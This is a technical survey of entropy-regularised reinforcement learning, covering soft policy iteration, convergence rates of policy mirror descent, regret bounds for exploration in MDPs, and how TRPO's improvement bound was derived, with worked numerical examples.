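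This argument requires finitely many actions, exact evaluation and a fully solved improvement step. Having finitely many actions bounds the entropy, so the bonus can't become infinite. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the exact algorithm can be run only in the tabular case. The proof also requires a single member of Π to solve the improvement problem in every state. This doesn't restrict a table, but it does restrict a neural network, which shares parameters across states. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so we can't use it to estimate how many updates are needed.

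### The convex view

The value of a policy is not a concave function of its action probabilities, because the probabilities at successive steps are multiplied together. Neu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by optimising, instead of π(a|s), the long-run fraction of time μ(s,a) that the agent spends in state s taking action a. They study the average reward per step, Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in μ. The constraints that the frequencies add up to one and that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it are also linear.

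The robot's battery goes low in half of the hours it works on a full charge, so the fraction of hours it spends charging a low battery must be half the fraction it spends working on a full one. A robot that always works ends up earning 1 per hour, and one that charges whenever the battery is low earns 2.67. A robot that tosses a coin between working and charging when the battery is low earns 2.25, not the midpoint of 1.83, so reward is not linear in the policy. Averaging the first two robots' frequencies does give 1.83, which is what a robot earns if it charges a low battery a quarter of the time.

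In these variables, the entropy bonus becomes the conditional entropy, −Σ μ(s,a) log(μ(s,a)/μ(s)), where μ(s) is the total time spent in state s. Neu and colleagues had to prove that it is concave, since μ appears in the denominator as well. They took the negative conditional entropy and measured how far it lies above its tangent at some other point μ′. Its gradient at μ′ is log π′(a|s), and the gap works out to

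Σ μ(s) × KL(π(·|s)‖π′(·|s)).

KL divergence is never negative, so the function never lies below its tangents and is therefore convex. The gap between the function and its tangent is also the KL penalty in policy mirror descent, with each state weighted by how often the new policy visits it. Neu and colleagues used this connection to show that the exact version of TRPO is equivalent to the algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues.

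The soft Bellman equations then follow from attaching a multiplier to each constraint. Let V(s) be the multiplier for the flow through state s, and λ the one for the requirement that the frequencies sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to μ(s,a) to zero gives

τ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) − λ + (expected V of the next state) − V(s).

Since the probabilities in each state must sum to one,

V(s) = τ log Σ exp((r(s,a) − λ + expected V of the next state)/τ).

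This is the average-reward version of the soft Bellman equation. The values are the Lagrange multipliers of the flow constraints, and λ is the highest achievable average of reward plus bonus. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) formulates the discounted case the same way, as a linear programme with a conditional entropy term.

In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) reach the same equations by subtracting a penalty Ω(π(·|s)) inside each state's Bellman equation, rather than working with the frequencies. Ω can be any strongly convex function, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The best achievable value of Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − Ω then replaces the maximum, and for negative entropy it is the log-sum-exp. Geist and colleagues proved that the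 resulting operators still contract by γ and that the optimal policy is unique. The theory also covers algorithms that evaluate each policy only partially, by applying its Bellman equation a fixed number of times.

Other penalties can behave differently from entropy. One such penalty is the negative of the Tsallis entropy, which equals half the sum of squared probabilities minus one half. In the two-action example, this penalty with any weight up to 1 gives the better action a probability of exactly 1, whereas the usual entropy bonus always gives the worse action some probability.

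### The regularised update

The entropy bonus adds −τ log πₖ(a|s) to the gradient, so mirror descent now maximises, in every state,

Σ p(a) × [Qₖ(s,a) − τ log πₖ(a|s)] − (1/η) × KL(p‖πₖ(·|s)).

The solution multiplies each old probability by the exponential of η times the expression in brackets:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) × exp(ηQₖ(s,a) − ητ log πₖ(a|s)) = πₖ(a|s)^(1−ητ) × exp(ηQₖ(s,a)).

At η = 1/τ, where only the Gibbs target remains, this is the improvement step of soft policy iteration when Π contains every policy.

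With a single state and two actions worth 1 and 0, each update multiplies the log-odds of the better action by 1 − ητ and then adds η. The table uses τ = 0.5 and η = 1.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the better action | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Probability of the better action | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The distance to the limit halves each time because 1 − ητ = 0.5.

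Some papers keep the entropy term exact in the maximisation instead of linearising it. Their update divides both exponents by 1 + ητ, so a step of η in their version is the same as a step of η/(1 + ητ) in the version above. They can therefore allow any positive step size, and their update approaches soft policy iteration as η goes to infinity.

### What makes the convergence geometric

Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a proof that stays close to the regret argument for Hedge. Let δₖ be how far the current policy falls short of the regularised optimum in regularised value, and let Dₖ be the KL divergence from the regularised optimal policy to the current one. Average both over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. In the notation used here, the core of the proof is

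δₖ₊₁ + Dₖ₊₁/η ≤ γδₖ + (1 − ητ) × Dₖ/η.

If τ = 0, the KL term has the same weight on both sides, so the KL terms cancel in pairs when we add up the rounds, as they did for Hedge, and we get a 1/T rate. If τ is positive, the KL term loses a fraction ητ of its weight in each round, so the whole left side is multiplied by at most max(γ, 1 − ητ). The extra shrinkage comes from the curvature of the entropy, which makes a policy that differs from the regularised optimum lose regularised value even where two actions have equal Q-values. Once ητ is at least 1 − γ, the factor is γ, the same as for policy iteration.

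Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, used the contraction property instead. In soft policy iteration, the new policy's Q-values are at least as high as those obtained by applying the soft Bellman equation once to the old Q-values. Applying the equation multiplies the error by at most γ, so the same bound holds for the policy update. For smaller steps, they tracked the errors in the Q-values and the log-probabilities together and obtained a contraction factor of 1 − (1−γ)ητ per step.

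Cen and colleagues bound the error in the worst state and the error in the policy itself, while Lan's quantities are averages. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several such results. It lists a 2023 method by Zhan and colleagues that covers a broad class of convex regularisers and has the same factor as Cen and colleagues' method after relabelling the step size. The paper's own proof gives a factor of max(γ, 1 − ητ) for any positive step size. The table shows how many updates it takes to cut the error a hundredfold with each factor at γ = 0.9, ignoring constants.

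| ητ | Factor 1 − (1−γ)ητ (Cen and colleagues) | Factor max(γ, 1 − ητ) (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 459 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 4,603 | 459 |

Soft policy iteration converges even faster near the optimum. Cen and colleagues proved that once every log-probability is within 1 of its optimal value and stays there, each update roughly squares the error, provided that the optimal policy visits every state. This is because the regularised objective is flat at its peak, so an error of size ε in the log-probabilities lowers the value by only about ε². The next policy's log-probability error is proportional to that loss in value. For the robot at τ = 1, starting from a policy that acts at random, the value error in the low state falls from 2.4 to 0.13 after one update and 0.0003 after two. A guarantee that the error shrinks by a factor of γ = 0.8 per update would only ensure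 an error of at most 1.6 after two.

### The price in reward

All of these rates measure the distance to the regularised optimum. The policy at that optimum gives up at most τ log|A|/(1−γ) in reward, because it earns at least as much reward plus bonus as the true optimal policy, and the bonus is at most τ log|A| per step.

Geist and colleagues proved the general version, in which the range of the penalty Ω replaces τ log|A|. For 1,000 actions, the range is 6.9 for entropy and just under 0.5 for the squared penalty, so the squared penalty gives a much smaller bound on the loss at the same weight.

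The bound is often pessimistic. At τ = 1 it limits the robot's loss to 3.5, but the actual loss is about 1.0 starting from a charged battery and 1.1 from a low one. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 0.35, and the actual loss is below 0.0001. With one state and two actions whose values differ by Δ, the exact loss is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)). For a fixed Δ, this vanishes exponentially fast as τ falls. Across all Δ, the loss is largest at Δ ≈ 1.28τ, where it is 0.28τ, so no guarantee for all problems can be better than proportional to τ. The loss can also build up over a long horizon, and in some experiments the bias ruins the result.

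Cen and colleagues set τ = (1−γ)ε/(4 log|A|) to come within ε of the true optimum. For γ = 0.9, two actions and ε = 0.1, τ is 0.0036. If η stays fixed, the number of updates grows like 1/(ητ), and so like 1/ε up to a logarithmic factor. Mirror descent already has this rate without a bonus, though Cen and colleagues note that their constants are better once η is large enough.

Setting η = 1/τ keeps the geometric rate, but here it means a step size of 277. An action whose Q-value is 0.02 higher than another's then becomes 256 times as likely as the other after one update, so the algorithm is nearly policy iteration. Johnson and colleagues showed that, with exact Q-values, large steps converge geometrically without any entropy bonus. The bonus therefore does not explain why this version finds the true optimum quickly.

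### Lowering the temperature during training

Lowering the temperature over time can remove the bias. Suppose the agent runs soft policy iteration until its error is no larger than the bias bound, then halves τ and repeats. Halving τ moves the target, which adds at most half of the old bias bound to the error, so the agent must cut its error by a factor of three before the next halving. At γ = 0.9 this takes 11 updates however small τ is, so reducing the bias bound a thousandfold takes about 110 updates. But the step size η doubles in every phase. If η is fixed instead, each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and the total number of updates is again proportional to 1/ε.

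Lan proved a result of this type for a method that adds a small regulariser and adjusts it during the run. The method converges geometrically for any convex regulariser in the original objective, even if that objective has none.

Neu and colleagues classify methods with falling temperatures as dual averaging, in which each policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus whose weight decreases. In a single state, the schedule τₖ = 1/(ηk) gives πₖ ∝ exp(ηkQ), which is Hedge started from the uniform distribution. In a larger MDP the two methods differ, because Hedge adds up the Q-values of all past policies. In Neu and colleagues' grid experiment, dual averaging with this schedule generally did slightly better than the mirror descent variants.

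### Critics that learn alongside the policy

The proofs so far assume that the critic finishes evaluating the current policy before the actor changes it. Practical critics instead use temporal-difference (TD) updates, which move the estimate of Q(s,a) a little towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The actor therefore changes the policy before the critic's estimates are accurate for the old one.

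Chen and colleagues showed that one such update per policy step can be enough. Their critic carries its estimates over from one policy to the next. If the transition probabilities are known and every entry receives a full Bellman update, regularised value converges with the factor max(γ, 1 − ητ), from any starting estimates. They then let the critic learn from a single stream of experience collected by another policy. For a given temperature, the number of observed transitions needed for an error of ε grows like

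1 / ((1−γ)⁵ × σ × ε),

apart from logarithms, where σ is how often the data visit the rarest state–action pair. This is a coverage condition. With 100 states and 10 actions, σ is at most 0.001. Jia and Lan (2026), in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, also replaced full evaluation with single Bellman updates and proved a geometric rate for known transitions, using a different schedule of step sizes.

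A sample count proportional to 1/ε is better than the usual 1/ε², but again it applies to the regularised problem. In Lan's bounds, the count is proportional to |S||A|/(τε) with a bonus of weight τ and to |S||A|/ε² without one. The bias bound requires τ to be proportional to ε, which makes the first count proportional to |S||A|/ε² as well, so these bounds show no improvement for the original problem.

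Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, found that when the actor follows an ordinary gradient estimated from samples, the bonus also makes the sampling noise die out as the policy improves. Each sampled gradient is proportional to a regularised advantage, and these advantages are all zero at the regularised optimum, where Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action. With an exact critic, the number of samples needed grows only like log(1/ε). With a learned critic updated several times per actor step, it grows like 1/ε.

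The constants in this result are enormous. The rate depends on the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives any action. For ten equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the proof guarantees only that this probability is at least about e^(−165,000). When the Q-values are exact, the natural gradient's rate does not depend on this probability.

*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extended the geometric rate to policies built from fixed features, up to an error that depends on how well the features fit. The bonus again helps by keeping every action's probability away from zero, so the agent still collects data on all of them.

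### Continuous actions

Robots and other control systems often choose from a continuum of actions, such as any torque between 0 and 1. A policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution then has no upper bound. For example, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over an interval of width 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9, and narrower intervals give larger values. With a finite action set A, the divergence is at most log|A|.

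In *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces*, Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) showed why this is dangerous with a learned critic. Their critic is a weighted sum of fixed features. Its weights can grow with the policy's KL divergence, which in turn grows with the weights. With finitely many actions, the cap on KL divergence stops this feedback loop.

For continuous actions and one TD update per policy step, they proved stability only if

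√32 × γ < (1−γ)(1−√γ) × λ,

where λ measures how well the features and the critic's data cover all directions and cannot exceed 1. Even in the best case, this requires γ below about 0.11, a horizon of little more than one step. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, so the method could be stable at the discount factors people use, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

More critic updates per policy update solve the problem for every γ, as long as the features can represent the Q-values of every policy exactly. Zorba and colleagues proved that the policy and critic remain stable if the number of critic updates per policy update grows like the logarithm of the total number of policy updates. If it grows linearly and the data cover the right states, convergence is geometric again. At γ = 0.9, the stability theorem requires more than 500,000 times that logarithm in critic updates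 per policy update, which is far more than is used in practice.

*Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (Zorba, Siska and Szpruch, 2026) finds the same structure in an idealised version in continuous time. The error of the best policy so far falls roughly as e^(−τt/2), but only if the critic's learning speed, relative to the actor's, increases exponentially with time t.

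## Proofs for agents that must explore an unknown environment

The proofs so far assume that the agent has exact Q-values, or at least data that already include every state and action. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has neither, so it must learn the rewards and transition probabilities by acting, and it gets information only about the actions it tries.

Suppose the delivery robot does not know what charging does, and it starts each ten-hour day with a low battery. If it always works, it earns 10 a day and learns nothing about charging. The best policy would earn about 25.2 a day.

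*Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that convergence proofs for TRPO, PPO and natural policy gradient usually avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume a simulator that the agent can query in any state. Others assume a limit on the ratio of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the agent does. For the robot that always works, that ratio is infinite, because it never reaches the charged state.

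### Regret over episodes

The standard setting has K episodes of H steps each, without discounting. Regret is the total shortfall of the policies the agent actually ran:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(s₁) − Vₖ(s₁)],

where s₁ is the starting state. If the rewards change between episodes, the comparison is with the single policy that would have earned the most over all K episodes. The robot that always works adds 15.2 to its regret every day, so its regret grows in proportion to K. If regret grows only like √K, the average shortfall falls like 1/√K, and a policy picked at random from those the agent ran is within ε of the best after roughly 1/ε² episodes. Unlike a guarantee for the final policy, regret also includes the cost of mistakes made while learning.

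The difficulty depends on how much of the reward function the agent sees. With full information, it sees the whole function after each episode, while with bandit feedback it sees only the rewards of the actions it took. In the bounds below, |S| counts a state once for each step at which the agent can be in it, and logarithmic factors are omitted unless shown.

### Mirror descent over state–action frequencies

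Even-Dar and colleagues handled changing rewards with a separate learner in each state. Zimin and Neu (2013), in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, used a single learner that makes one decision per episode. It picks the frequencies μ(s,a), here the probabilities that the agent visits state s during the episode and takes action a there. Because expected reward is linear in these frequencies, the standard theory of mirror descent applies to the whole MDP at once.

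The transition probabilities are known in this version. After each episode, the algorithm multiplies every frequency by the exponential of η times its reward, as Hedge does. The result usually breaks the rule that the agent must enter a state as often as it leaves it, so the algorithm then moves to the valid frequencies with the smallest KL divergence from it. The two steps together give

μₖ₊₁(s,a) ∝ μₖ(s,a) × exp(η r(s,a) + expected v(next state) − v(s)).

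The function v has one number per state and serves as a value function. It comes from minimising a convex function, whereas Even-Dar and colleagues solve the Bellman equations.

With bandit feedback, the agent has to estimate the rewards it did not see. It works with losses, 1 − r, and divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state–action pair. If the agent visits a pair in 1% of episodes and the loss there is 0.5, the estimate is 50 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, which is correct on average. Estimates this large do not ruin the regret bound, because the bound weights each squared estimate by the pair's frequency. The expected contribution here is 0.01 × 0.01 × 50² = 0.25, and it can never exceed 1, even for very rare pairs.

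The resulting regret is at most 2H√(K log(|S||A|/H)) with full information and 2√(H|S||A|K log(|S||A|/H)) with bandit feedback. For 10 steps, 10 states at each step, two actions and 10,000 episodes, these bounds are 0.35 and 1.55 per episode, where the maximum reward is 10. Zimin and Neu also showed that no algorithm can do much better.

### Unknown transitions

*Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) extended the method to unknown transitions with full information. The algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and accepts any transition probabilities close enough to the observed proportions. The tolerance shrinks like 1/√N after N visits. Mirror descent runs over all the frequencies that are possible under some accepted set of probabilities. The agent is optimistic because the optimisation chooses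 the transition probabilities as well as the policy, so it can choose probabilities under which a rarely tried action leads somewhere good.

Their regret is of order H|S|√(|A|K), while the best known lower bound was H√(|S||A|K), smaller by a factor of √|S|. Two papers closed this gap in November 2026, even for bandit feedback. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) proved the matching upper bound with high probability, and *B²OMD* (Zhang, 2026) proved it for the average regret.

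Zhang traces the extra factor to earlier proofs' practice of adding up the errors in the transition probabilities over all possible next states. But the agent's reward depends only on the average value of the next state, in which many of these errors cancel. Both new algorithms estimate how much the transition errors distort the value and add that estimate to the losses used by mirror descent. Li and Tsuchiya do this with temporal-difference errors. Zhang holds each policy fixed for a block of episodes, which gives the agent enough data to estimate the policy's value.

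The table applies the leading term of each bound to the example with 100 states and two actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Transitions | Rewards the agent sees | Episodes until average regret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | All | 100 |
| Known | Its own | 2,000 |
| Unknown, 2019 bound | All | 2,000,000 |
| Unknown, 2026 bounds | Its own | 20,000 |

The last row describes the rate for very long runs. Li and Tsuchiya's bound also contains a term that does not grow with K, which in this example is about 8 × 10¹⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors. The leading term exceeds it only after more than 10¹⁷ episodes.

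Zhang points out that seeing every reward gives an agent no real advantage when the transitions are unknown. The lower bound still holds for such an agent, because the hard examples used to prove it share one fixed reward function and differ only in their transitions.

All of these results require the transition probabilities to stay fixed. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary change them in every episode and proves that the best possible regret is of order √((|S||A|)^H K), where |S| and |A| now count the states and actions at a single step. With 10 states, two actions and 10 steps, the quantity under the root is about 10¹³ × K. This result limits how fast any algorithm can learn, whereas the earlier hardness result concerned computing time. The best policy may also have to remember earlier states in the episode, since these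 can reveal which transition probabilities the adversary chose.

### Optimistic policy optimisation, step by step

TRPO, PPO and similar algorithms adjust the action probabilities in each state and never handle frequencies directly. *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Efroni, Shani and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to prefer this. Each state's update has a closed form, while the frequency method must solve a large convex problem in every episode. It is also unclear how to solve that problem when a neural network represents the frequencies.

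Their algorithm for fixed but unknown rewards repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy for one episode and record what happens.
2. Estimate each action's average reward and transition probabilities from all the data so far.
3. Compute the current policy's Q-values in this estimated model, working back from the last step. Add a bonus of order H√(n/N) to each reward, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and n is the number of possible next states. Cap the Q-values at the largest total the agent could possibly earn.
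4. Apply Hedge's update to these optimistic Q-values in every state, including states the agent did not visit.

For the robot that has never charged, the bonus raises the estimated Q-value of charging to the cap, which is 4 × 10 = 40 with ten hours left. The Q-value of working is about 10. With η = 0.1, one update multiplies the odds of charging by e³, or about 20. The robot soon tries charging, and as the count N grows, the bonus shrinks and the estimate approaches the true value.

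Cai and colleagues had earlier proved a regret bound for a similar algorithm, optimistic PPO, which replaces the counts with a regression on d known features of the transitions. The bound is of order dH²√K and holds even if the rewards change adversarially, as long as the agent sees them in full.

### How the regret splits

Write Q̂ and V̂ for the optimistic estimates. A version of the performance difference lemma for estimated values splits the regret into three sums:

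- Hedge's regret on Q̂, in the states that the best policy visits;
- the amount by which Q̂ falls below the true reward plus the expected V̂ of the next state, along the best policy's path;
- the amount by which Q̂ exceeds the same quantity, along the agent's own path.

The agent can't measure errors along the best policy's path, because it may never have been there. The bonus is just large enough that, with high probability, Q̂ never falls below that quantity anywhere, so the middle sum is at most zero. Along the agent's own path, Q̂ is too high by at most twice the bonus. Apart from random fluctuations,

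regret ≤ (Hedge's regret on Q̂) + 2 × (the bonuses at the actions the agent took).

The proof needs no coverage assumption because the bonus at a state adds to the regret bound only when the agent visits that state, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate.

Hedge contributes at most H²√(2K log|A|) to the regret. For the bonuses, a state-action pair that the agent has tried N times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. The sum over pairs is largest, at about 2√(|S||A|HK), when the agent spreads its HK steps evenly over all |S||A| of them. Multiplying by the size of the bonus gives a total of order H|S|√(|A|K).

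In the example with 100 states, after two million episodes, Hedge contributes about 0.08 per episode to the bound and the bonuses contribute about 1, ignoring the constants in the bonus term. Most of the bound therefore comes from having to learn how the environment works.

Cai and colleagues asked whether the KL penalty, which only slows the agent down when Q-values are exact, also hurts when they must be estimated. It does not worsen the rate at which regret grows with the number of episodes K, because no algorithm can beat √K growth with estimated values and Hedge's KL-penalised updates already achieve it.

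### Adversarial rewards and bandit feedback together

If the losses can change and the agent sees only those it incurs, Efroni and colleagues' regret bound grows like K^(2/3). The agent must again divide observed losses by visiting probabilities, which makes some estimated Q-values very large, so their proof needs a smaller step size to keep Hedge stable.

The performance difference lemma weights each state by how often the best policy visits it, but the agent's estimates are accurate only in the states it visits itself. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) explains that separate updates in each state can therefore explore too little. A "dilated" bonus corrects this. The agent computes it like a Q-value, so an action's bonus is also larger if it leads to poorly explored states later. The proof can then measure the regret caused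 by uncertainty along the agent's own path.

This restored √K growth in 2021, but a gap remains. According to Zhang, the best bounds for separate updates with bandit feedback are H|S|√(|A|K) and H^(5/2)√(|S||A|K), both above the H√(|S||A|K) that frequency methods reach. Nobody has shown whether the gap comes from policy optimisation itself or only from the current proofs.

### Large state spaces

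Visit counts are useless if the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Politex (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2019) runs Hedge on Q-values estimated from features, without an exploration bonus. Its regret grows like T^(3/4) over T steps. The proof assumes that every policy mixes quickly, so the agent doesn't need to seek out new states.

The bonus method extends to features, but its guarantees depend on how the model uses them. In Cai and colleagues' model, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is a weighted sum of known features of (s, a, s′). Most later papers call this a linear mixture MDP and reserve "linear MDP" for a model that multiplies known features of (s, a) by unknown functions of s′. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that neither model includes the other, so Cai and colleagues' theorem does not cover linear MDPs.

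Hedge makes the linear MDP harder. Its policy depends on every Q-estimate the agent has made, so the set of policies it might be running grows with each update, and proving that the critic is accurate for all of them at once takes more and more data. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2025) reviews progress on this problem. The first solution, in 2020, needed about 1/ε¹¹ samples to come within ε of the best policy, and two papers reached the ideal 1/ε² for linear MDPs in 2024.

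Tan and colleagues reached 1/ε² for general classes of functions, including neural networks, if the environment has a bounded "Bellman eluder dimension" d. This number measures, roughly, how often a critic that fits all past data can still be badly wrong about new data. Their algorithm's critic is the most optimistic function that fits the data. It learns from all past experience and estimates the optimal Q-values instead of the current policy's. The critic changes rarely, and the actor restarts from scratch with each change. The set of possible policies stays small because it grows only when the critic changes.

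The leading term in the number of episodes is dH⁵ log|A|/ε², which is about 14 million for d = 200, H = 10, two actions and ε = 1. Finding the most optimistic function in a large class is also difficult. Tan and colleagues also give a version without optimism, but it needs existing data that cover the states and actions of a good policy.

### Whether an entropy bonus is enough

In everything above, the agent explores because of a bonus that shrinks as it learns. The entropy bonus does not always have the same effect, though people often credit it with doing so because it keeps the policy random. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives a very simple problem on which the entropy bonus fails.

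There is one state, and each episode is a single choice. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent doesn't know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. Trying action 2 once reveals its reward and loses at most 3 relative to action 1. Soft Q-learning, the value-based relative of soft policy iteration, instead chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/τ). If the agent considers 2 and −2 equally likely, its Q estimate for action 2 is 0.

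With 100 actions, where every action except action 2 pays 0.99, soft Q-learning with τ = 0.1 tries action 2 about once in two million rounds. With τ = 1 it tries action 2 about once in 267 rounds, but even after learning that this action pays 2, it would choose it less than 3% of the time. The temperature adds the same randomness to actions the agent has never tried as to actions it has tried a thousand times.

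K-learning uses the same formula but changes the value inside the exponential. In this problem, the estimate of each action becomes

τ log E[exp(reward/τ)],

where the average E is over the agent's beliefs about the reward. If the agent is certain, this is just the reward. For action 2 at τ = 0.1 it is 1.93, so K-learning chooses action 2 about 99% of the time in the first round. After one try the uncertainty is gone, and so is the extra value.

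K-learning also has a regret bound for full MDPs. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) describes it as essentially the same as the bound for posterior sampling. Posterior sampling draws one plausible environment at random before each episode and follows the best policy for it. Both bounds hold on average over environments drawn from the agent's prior beliefs, so they are weaker than the worst-case bounds above.

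The difference grows with longer tasks. In DeepSea, a standard test, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and reaches the reward in the bottom right only by moving right at every step. A policy that picks directions at random succeeds about once in 16,384 episodes on a grid of depth 14, and about once in a billion at depth 30. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) compared methods using neural networks. Soft Q-learning and a plain actor-critic solved depths only up to about 14 within 100,000 episodes, while a method that tracks its uncertainty solved depth 100 within 40,000. DeepSea is designed to be hard for undirected exploration, and O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that entropy-based methods do well where exploration isn't the bottleneck.

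By contrast, Yan Li and Guanghui Lan proved in *Policy Mirror Descent Inherently Explores Action Space* (2023) that policy mirror descent can reach an error of ε with about 1/ε² samples and no exploration mechanism. The proof assumes that every policy the algorithm produces mixes quickly and visits every state with at least some fixed probability. These assumptions remove the difficulty of reaching distant states, which is what makes DeepSea hard, and leave only the problem of choosing among actions.

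In the single-state problem with 100 actions, a Hedge learner that starts from the uniform distribution would at first try action 2 about once in 100 rounds, and it would move away from that distribution only gradually. Dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it keeps the loss estimates right on average, as in Zimin and Neu's algorithm. Soft Q-learning fails because it switches immediately to a policy based on an untested estimate.

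An entropy bonus may also help when the environment drifts. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive a rule that sets the temperature in proportion to the square root of how fast the best policy is changing. They stress that the temperature controls how random the policy is overall and does not direct the agent to unfamiliar states. However, their proof ties the step size to the temperature, and in their bound it is the step size that lets the learner follow the drift. The entropy bonus itself only makes the bound worse, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a higher temperature to a larger step.

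### Logarithmic regret with a KL penalty

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Heyang Zhao et al., 2025) analyses another optimistic algorithm, whose objective is reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. The paper proves that regret on this objective grows like (log K)/τ, whereas the lower bound for reward alone grows like √K.

The case of a single state shows why. If π* is the best policy for the regularised objective, any other policy π falls short of it by exactly τ × KL(π‖π*). If the agent applies the formula for π* to slightly wrong reward estimates, its loss is proportional to the square of the error, as it was for soft policy iteration near the optimum. With two actions worth 1 and 0, τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, overestimating the better action by 0.1 leads to a loss of about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.01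 to a loss of about 0.00001. After k rounds the errors are typically of order 1/√k, so the loss in each round is about 1/k, and the total over K rounds grows as log K. Without the penalty, an error of 1/√k can make the agent pick the wrong action and lose that much, and the total grows as √K.

This regret is measured against the regularised optimum, so it leaves out the reward lost to regularisation. In this one-state problem with a uniform reference policy, the regret in plain reward is at most about τK log|A| + C(log K)/τ, for some constant C. This bound is smallest when τ is about √(C log K/(K log|A|)), where it again grows like √K, up to a logarithm. The faster rate is useful when staying near the reference policy is part of the goal, as it can be when the reference is a pretrained language model.

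## How soft actor-critic and related algorithms were derived from the proofs

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms cannot run a separate Hedge learner in every state, because one neural network represents the policy in all of them. Their designers usually started from a procedure with a proof and replaced the steps that a network cannot carry out, and each replacement removes something the proof relied on.

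### TRPO and its improvement bound

Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π. The performance difference lemma gives the exact gain from an update as the new policy's advantages weighted by the states the new policy visits. Before the update, the agent has no data on those visits. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore substituted the old policy's visits and maximised

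L(πnew) = J(πold) + Σ ρold(s) Σ πnew(a|s) Aold(s,a),

where ρold(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the old policy. L and J agree for very small changes, but that doesn't reveal how large a step is safe. Their theorem does:

J(πnew) ≥ L(πnew) − C × maxₛ KL(πold‖πnew), with C = 4γε/(1−γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The proof runs the two policies side by side with shared randomness, so that in any state they choose different actions with probability at most α. L correctly accounts for the effect of the first disagreement, so an error arises only if the policies disagree at least twice. This happens with probability of order α², and α² is at most the KL divergence.

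If the policy doesn't change, the right side equals J(πold). An agent that maximises the right side at every update therefore never gets worse.

The steps guaranteed to improve the policy are tiny. If the delivery robot starts with a charged battery and chooses between working and charging with equal probability in both states, ε is 1.625 and C is 130. The best guaranteed step then raises the probability of the better action in each state from 0.50 to about 0.52, whereas Hedge with η = 1 would raise the probability of working on a charged battery to 0.96. At γ = 0.99, with advantages of up to 1, C is 39,600.

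In TRPO, Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit δ on the KL divergence, which they set to 0.01 in their locomotion experiments. If the robot used all of that limit in both states, the probabilities would rise from 0.50 to 0.57. The theorem would then guarantee only that performance falls by at most 0.4, not that it improves. TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the maximum, so a state that accounts for 1% of the visits could use the whole limit and move its probabilities from 0.50 to 0.96 in one update. The theorem assumes exact advantages, but TRPO estimates them from samples. It then finds an approximate natural gradient direction and shortens the step until the KL divergence measured on the batch is within the limit.

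*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) said the choice of an average limit had until then been "heuristically motivated", and proved that one update under such a limit loses at most √(2δ) × γε′/(1−γ)², where ε′ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 0.1, this bound is 140. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already described TRPO as "theoretically justified" in the limited sense that a suitable δ can bound the worst-case loss, which still allows the policy to get worse.

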